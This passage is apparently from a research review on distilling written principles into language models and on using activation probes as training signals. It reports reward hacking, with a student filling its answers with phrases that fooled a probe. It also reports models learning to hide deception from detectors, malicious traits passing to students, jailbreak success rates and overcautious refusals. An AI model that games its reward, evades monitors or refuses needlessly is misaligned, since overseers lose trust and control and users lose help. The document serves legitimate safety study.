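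One result complicates the distinction between safety and style, because the student learned a good deal about refusing from supposedly irrelevant tokens. The untrained 1.7-billion-parameter model handled 54.4% of harmful requests safely. Training only on function words and punctuation raised this to 75.6%, and training only on tokens where teacher and student had the same first choice raised it to 79.3%. Tokens about assessing risk were far more effective for their number. Training only on these raised the rate to 89.3%, with fewer than one such token for every two responses.

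A different problem arises when the principles call for something the student never does. *EDGE-OPD* (Lazaridis, Bates and colleagues, 2026) tried to teach a 4-billion-parameter model a new name by showing the teacher a paragraph about its identity. Its version of self-distillation scored only the tokens that the student had sampled, and the student never learned the name because it never wrote it. The researchers then put the paragraph in the student's prompt for half of its practice responses, but left it out when computing the student's probabilities for the update. With this change, the student gave the new name in 52% to 67% of answers to questions about its identity, depending on the variant.

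EDGE-OPD also trains only on tokens that the privileged text makes more likely. Training on these tokens was enough to teach the name, while training on the tokens that the text made less likely never taught it. But for worked mathematics solutions, the same filter reduced accuracy on AIME 2025 from 53.1% to at most 39.2%. Lazaridis and colleagues suggest that the filter selected tokens that revealed the answer. A filter that suits a fixed fact or principle may therefore work poorly for case-specific information. Lazaridis and colleagues did not test safety training, but a model that never asks about missing facts could need the same kind of guided practice.

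### Better judgment or more refusals

Most of these safety scores measure whether a model refuses openly harmful requests. A model can raise its scores by learning to refuse requests on certain topics, without learning the principle behind the refusal. Tests with harmless requests catch the crudest version of this shortcut, but they don't show whether the model can apply the principle to a new kind of case.

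Fu and colleagues tested OPSA against attacks that were not in its training. It was best at resisting prefilling, in which an attacker forces the model's answer to begin with compliant text. On the smallest DeepSeek model, prefilling succeeded 14.3% of the time with ThinkSafe and 3.6% with OPSA. OPSA reduced the success rate to zero on two of the Qwen models. This generalization fits the finding that OPSA's corrections fall early in the answer.

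OPSA was less reliable against an attacking model that rewrites its request after each failure. On three of the five models, this attack succeeded more often with OPSA than with ThinkSafe. Average success rates can also make a model look safer than it is. Human-written jailbreaks worked only 0.7% of the time on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, but at least one succeeded for 61.6% of the harmful tasks tested.

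Tests of situational safety come closer to measuring judgment, because an image can make an otherwise ordinary request dangerous. On SIUO, one such test, the 4-billion-parameter model in Wen and colleagues' study gave safe answers 68.9% of the time before training. This fell to 60.5% after training with a teacher that had no constitution and rose to 78.4% with COPSD. On MSS-Bench, the corresponding figures were 77.3%, 69.5% and 83.5%. COPSD also improved effectiveness scores on both tests, so the model wasn't simply refusing more. Unlike BeaverTails-V, neither test supplied training examples.

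This is the best evidence in these studies that written principles can improve behaviour in unfamiliar situations, but the gain varied between models. On SIUO, the constitution added 6.6 points for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and only 1.2 for InternVL. A model can also score well on SIUO and still give terse, unhelpful answers elsewhere, as did the overcautious student from the pilot study, which scored 77.8% for safety and 90.4% for effectiveness.

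PolicyAlign also did well with medical, legal and financial policies. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average harmfulness of answers fell from 3.94 to 2.08 on a legal test and from 4.29 to 2.21 on a financial one. But Wu and colleagues appear to have trained on each domain's policy separately, so their results suggest only that a developer can repeat the method with a new policy. They don't show whether a model trained on medical principles will apply them to finance. A stricter test would be to train a model to ask for missing facts before recommending a dose, then check whether it asks about income and debts before recommending a loan.

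### What else crosses from teacher to student

A teacher can pass on more than the developer intended. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave teachers a preference for a particular animal and had them write text consisting only of numbers. They removed any mention of the animal, trained students on the numbers and tested the students' preferences. The teacher's preferred animal stood out from all the alternatives in only two of 16 cases with 1,000 examples, but in 14 with 40,000. Smaller datasets sometimes produced a related preference, such as lions when the teacher favoured tigers.

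The same thing happened with a more worrying trait, a malicious persona. Students trained on text from a malicious teacher gave unsafe answers to 10.7% of test questions after 10,000 examples and 33.7% after 40,000, compared with 2% for students of an ordinary teacher. Dong and colleagues conclude that reading the training text or running a small pilot may not reveal what a student will learn at full scale. Even without malicious traits, a teacher that has read a constitution can pass on any side effect of reading it, including in answers unrelated to safety.

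Repeating the process can cause a different failure. In October 2026, Abdel Sadek and colleagues reported that models could become unsafe through repeated self-distillation, even though they began with safe responses and the teacher's extra context was harmless. In the worst cases, compliance with harmful test requests rose from about 30% to more than 90% in two 14-billion-parameter models. The effect was usually weaker when training used the student's own responses. It also appeared when the extra context was feedback from a simulated user who approved of the models' refusals, and it was stronger in larger models.

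These figures come from the point in training when each model was most compliant, and the models eventually began to produce nonsense. The figures therefore show what can happen rather than what a typical training run would do. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that the extra context slightly changes the first few tokens of an answer, and that the change grows as each updated student becomes the next teacher. Consistent with this, the largest changes occurred at the start of answers, where OPSA also makes its safety corrections. OPSA's frozen teacher should prevent this particular feedback loop because its targets never change.

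Training from text does have an advantage over training from rewards because people can read the text. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model over thousands of attempts and leaves no plain statement of what the model has learned. If a grader has a flaw, the model can learn to exploit it without anyone noticing. A developer could instead search for written advice that helps the model perform a task, have people edit or reject the advice, and only then distil it into the model. Optimizing for a high score would then mostly change a document that people can inspect.

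Reading the principles still gives only a partial idea of their effects. Wen and colleagues' constitution gave specific instructions for handling manageable requests, so a reader might not have expected such terse answers. The extra context in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments also looked harmless. Developers therefore need to examine what the teacher writes when given the text. Before training, they can measure the flip rate, and comparing answers with and without the principles could reveal lost detail or needless refusals. Neither check can detect problems that build up during training, so developers also need to test the student separately at full scale.

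## Can a model's internal activations guide training and stay informative?

A model can write an acceptable answer for a bad reason, and people who read only the answer may not notice. A probe provides another kind of evidence because it takes the model's activations as input. Developers can use the probe's output to check a finished model or as a training signal.

### What a probe reads

At every token, each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, 4,096 of them in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. If h is this list, the simplest probe computes

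z(h) = w · h + b.

Researchers fit the weights w and the constant b to labelled examples so that z is positive for, say, dishonest text and negative for honest text. They often measure a probe's quality by its AUC, the chance that a random dishonest example scores higher than a random honest one. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

Activations can only contain facts that the model has received or learned. In the dose example, a probe could not recover the child's weight, though it might detect signs that the stated dose is wrong. Activations also differ from every other training-only signal because the student produces them. Training the student can therefore change what its activations mean, while a pharmacist's reply would stay the same.

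A probe's cutoff can stop working even if the probe plays no part in training. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), researchers fitted a probe to tell problems with a derivable answer from problems without one, then kept it fixed while the model went through ordinary reinforcement learning. At first, a score above zero reliably meant that the answer was derivable. In ten of the runs, the problems without a derivable answer also had positive average scores after training, between +2 and +13, compared with +22 to +27 for the others. The probe still ranked the problems well, with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.99, so a new cutoff would have restored much of its accuracy.

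### Rewards from a frozen copy

Prasad and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, avoided this drift by running their reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model. They wanted to reduce hallucinations (false claims presented as fact) in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. Gemini 2.5 Pro used web search to check claims in Gemma's long answers, and the researchers trained four probes to imitate its work. Two probes find factual claims and estimate whether each is false. When they flag a claim, the model can keep, retract or correct it, and the other two probes grade the retractions and corrections. The reward is this grade multiplied by two scores that the original Gemma gives, for legibility and for staying on topic.

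Computing the rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,800. The researchers estimate that using Gemini as the grader would have cost $344,000.

The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model, but most of that reduction depends on running the probes in deployment. Only 10 percentage points came from the trained model's own answers. Another 35 came from inserting corrections as the model wrote, which made the rest of the answer more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. If the probes are strictly privileged information, available only in training, the benefit is the 10 points. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections, the untrained model produced roughly 30% fewer hallucinations. The trained model made about as many checkable claims per answer as the original (63.4 versus 63.6), so its improvement did not come from saying less.

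The reward probes still worked after training. In a test on one training run, they chose the best of 32 attempts as well from the trained model's activations as from the original model's. They also provided information that the model did not put into words. With 256 attempts from the original model, choosing with the probes succeeded nearly 15 points more often than choosing by the model's ratings of its own attempts. Prasad and colleagues suggest that this gap may exist because earlier training rewarded confident answers, or because the model's fact-checking computations are poorly connected to its output.

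Gemini both labelled the probes' training data and graded the results, so any errors it made consistently would not show up. The training was also fairly short. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) applied the same kind of reward to harmful answers and trained for longer. The frozen copy kept the size of a Llama model's activations within 3% of the original, though monitoring got worse in the last layers of a Mistral model. With longer training, the answers turned into long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which still scored as harmless. A frozen copy stops the student from changing what the probe reads, but the student can still learn to write text that the probe scores wrongly.

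Using a frozen copy also loses information about what led the student to write its text. The copy processes that text with the original weights, so the probe only detects how the original model represents it. This is enough to detect false claims, which appear in the text, but detecting a hidden motive would require the student's own activations.

### Probes that follow the student

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), from researchers in Zurich and Tübingen, does train on the student's own activations. At each step the student writes responses, one or more probes score every token, and an update reduces

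average over tokens of Σ_k max(0, 1 + z_k(h)) + β · KL(original ‖ student).

The first term is zero once every probe gives a score of −1 or lower. The second term, computed on ordinary requests, limits changes to the model's other behaviour. After each update, the researchers run the same labelled examples through the changed model and refit the probes to the new activations.

The researchers tested honesty on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure contradicts beliefs it states when asked plainly. One prompt is a request for an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed. The original 14-billion-parameter Qwen model made up stories of whistleblowers and suppressed records, while a trained version objected that the animal was real. The honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe and to 0.75 with a set of probes that flags a token if any probe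 in the set does. General ability stayed about the same. The exact gains are uncertain because the test used only 100 prompts, which the researchers also used to select checkpoints.

New probes fitted after training had an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99 on labelled responses like those used in training, compared with 0.99 before training. On MASK, similar probes had an AUC of only 0.73 before training and 0.69 to 0.72 after. Training lowered the AUC only slightly, but the probes were not reliable lie detectors on MASK even before training.

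The researchers compared frozen and refitted probes most fully on harmful requests, using two models with little or no tendency to refuse. With frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero, but harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Refitting the probes reduced harmfulness much further. By the end of training, a refitted linear probe's direction had turned by as much as 90 degrees, leaving it almost unrelated to the initial probe.

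However, the safer models explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. Many of their responses changed the subject or contained nothing usable, and some were broken text, especially from the Mistral model. The probe loss penalises bad responses but does not specify a good one. In the honesty experiment, by contrast, responses remained coherent and relevant.

### Choosing responses or penalising activations

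In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) tried two ways of training on probes with a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model that had no safety training. In the first, a probe picked the least and most toxic of five responses, and the model was trained to prefer the least toxic one. In the second, the model was trained to imitate toxic online comments, with a loss that also penalized the toxicity a frozen probe detected in the model's activations. The table also includes versions without probes.

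| Training | Toxic responses | AUC of original probes | AUC of retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences from a text classifier | 11% | not reported | 0.770 |
| Preferences from one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.926 |
| Preferences from ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.992 |
| Imitation, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.958 |
| Imitation, penalty from one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.973 |
| Imitation, penalty from ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.957 |

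The untrained model gave toxic responses 22% to 23% of the time. The penalty only slightly limited the harm from imitating toxic comments. It also made the original probe a little less accurate, but a retrained probe regained the lost accuracy.

The preference results are more surprising, because training on a text classifier made toxicity harder for probes to detect than training on the probes did. Wehner and Fritz suggest that learning preferences from a probe encourages the model to keep the distinction the probe detects. They ran each version once and describe the results as noisy, so this explanation is tentative. Still, the first row suggests that a probe can lose accuracy even if a developer never trains on it.

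Toxicity is usually visible in the text, which is probably why the text classifier reduced it most. Probes should help more with deception, since the text alone may not be enough to detect it.

### A teacher's activations as targets

In on-policy self-distillation, a worked solution changes the teacher's activations as well as its token probabilities. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PHF*, short for Privileged Hidden Flow, train the student on both. Matching activations number by number would be difficult because their meaning drifts during training, so the method compares how they move. If h_i is the activation at the i-th of up to 128 selected positions in a response, then h_(i+1) − h_i is a movement, and dividing it by its length gives a direction d_i. One part of the loss is the average of

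1 − d_i(student) · d_i(teacher).

Suppose activations had only two numbers. If the student moves from (1, 0) to (2, 0) and the teacher from (5, 3) to (6, 3), this part of the loss is zero because both moved by (1, 0), even though their positions differ. Other parts compare the angles between movements, within a layer and between neighbouring layers.

After 100 training steps, average accuracy on three mathematics competitions was 43.1% at 1.7 billion parameters, compared with 40.8% for ordinary self-distillation. It was 63.4% against 61.9% at 4 billion, and 65.9% against 64.3% at 8 billion. The differences are small for 90 problems, and matching directions alone did worse than ordinary self-distillation at two of the three sizes. Li and colleagues do not claim that the activations contain information missing from the teacher's probabilities. Training with mismatched solutions would help show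 whether the gain comes from the solution's content.

PHF has no detector for the student to evade, because nobody interprets the activations as honest or dishonest. The imitation gap could still be a problem, because the teacher's activations may depend on information the student doesn't receive.

### The dispute over training on detectors

Many AI safety researchers object to training on interpretability tools because a detector may stop working once it is used as a training target. In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky warned that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability". Zvi Mowshowitz argued in 2025 that developers should train only on a model's final output because they need the detector to detect misbehavior. *The Obfuscation Atlas* found that training against deception detectors can teach models to hide deception instead of being honest, though strong enough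 penalties can produce honest models.

Part of the dispute is about how the pressure reaches the detector. If the probe's score is in the loss, its gradient with respect to the student's weights θ is

∇z = w · ∂h/∂θ,

which indicates how to lower the reading even if the text stays the same. This is direct pressure. In reinforcement learning, the score affects only R in the update R · ∇ log π(y | x). Training makes high-scoring responses more likely but receives no gradient for changing the activations themselves. This pressure is indirect, and a frozen copy weakens it further because the student's activations no longer affect the score.

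Refitting the probe during training is harder to judge. A frozen probe puts pressure on one direction in the activations, and if that direction stops being informative, a developer can look for another. Refitting the probe as the student changes puts pressure on each new direction in turn, and enough of this might leave nothing for a simple probe to detect. This did not happen in the refitting experiments, but they lasted at most 50 steps.

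Developers can also keep some detectors out of training and use them only to check the result. Wehner and Fritz set aside two probes, which had AUCs of 0.94 to 0.99 after preference training on other probes. However, the same text classifier had labelled the examples for both groups of probes, so both could share its mistakes. A reserved detector is a stronger check if its labels and method also differ from those used in training.

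The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes defends a limited version of using a model's internal activations to guide training in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026). He agrees that the straightforward version is almost certainly a bad idea for language models, but argues that human brains already do something similar. People can feel distress when they believe a faraway friend is suffering, so the brain's reward system must respond to beliefs as well as to sights and sounds. Byrnes argues that this works because the brain updates beliefs and desires separately, so the reward changes what a person wants without directly rewriting the beliefs that triggered it.

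Language models have no such division, so a reward can change the same weights that produce the activations a probe reads. Goodfire's frozen copy crudely meets Byrnes's condition, because training never alters the network that supplies the readings. Byrnes later qualified his argument, saying that even with separate updates, the reward will reinforce any deception that happens not to trigger the detector. He thinks the approach is worth studying but accepts that it may fail.

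### One probe as a reward and as a baseline

*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a student project at Stanford, compares several uses of a single probe. The task was to combine a few given numbers into a target number, and a program could check every answer. A probe on a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had been through ordinary reinforcement learning predicted whether an answer was correct with an AUC of 0.98. Using the probe to choose among 16 answers, with no further training, raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%.

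When the same probe's score became the only reward, the average score rose from 0.45 to 0.99 over 100 steps while true accuracy fell from 57% to 32%. The probe had learned to rely on phrases such as "step by step", which tended to accompany correct answers in its training data. In a second run, the student learned to fill every response with such phrases, whether or not its arithmetic was correct. No gradient passed through the probe in either run, so that precaution alone does not make the probe a safe reward.

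Multiplying the probe's score by the program's verdict prevented the collapse, because a wrong answer could then earn at most 0.1. Accuracy on the first answer was 61.1%, compared with 58.3% for training on the program's verdict alone. This difference was not significant in the more conservative of two analyses.

Yeung and Ramaswamy also propose using the probe as a baseline. For response i in a group of G, the advantage would be

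A_i = r_i − (1/(G − 1)) · Σ_(j≠i) v_j,

where r_i is the program's reward and v_j is the probe's score for another response. The baseline does not depend on response i, so it leaves the expected update unchanged. If every probe score rose to 0.99, a correct answer, which earns 1, would still have an advantage of +0.01, and a wrong one that earns 0.1 would have −0.89. The students wrote the code for this version but did not run it, so the safety of the baseline is a theoretical result and the failure of the reward is an experimental one.

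The project's results and its argument about baselines fit the theory that a signal the student can alter is safest when it contributes least to the reward. Using the signal to choose among finished answers gives the student nothing to exploit, and using it as a baseline affects only the noise in the student's updates. The product gives the probe limited influence, and the collapse came when the probe determined the whole reward. Goodfire's probes had more influence than this pattern suggests they should, but they read a frozen copy of the model, their score was one of three in the reward, and retracting a doubtful claim was easy in the task they graded.

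The refitted probes are the main exception, since they supplied the only signal for honesty and were under direct pressure, yet honesty still improved. This may be because the student could change its activations but not the researchers' labels for which examples were dishonest, and each refit fitted the probe to those labels again. The labels served the same purpose as the checking program in the arithmetic task. For advice about a child's medicine, people would have to supply the labels, and the probe would relearn any consistent mistakes in those labels at each refit.
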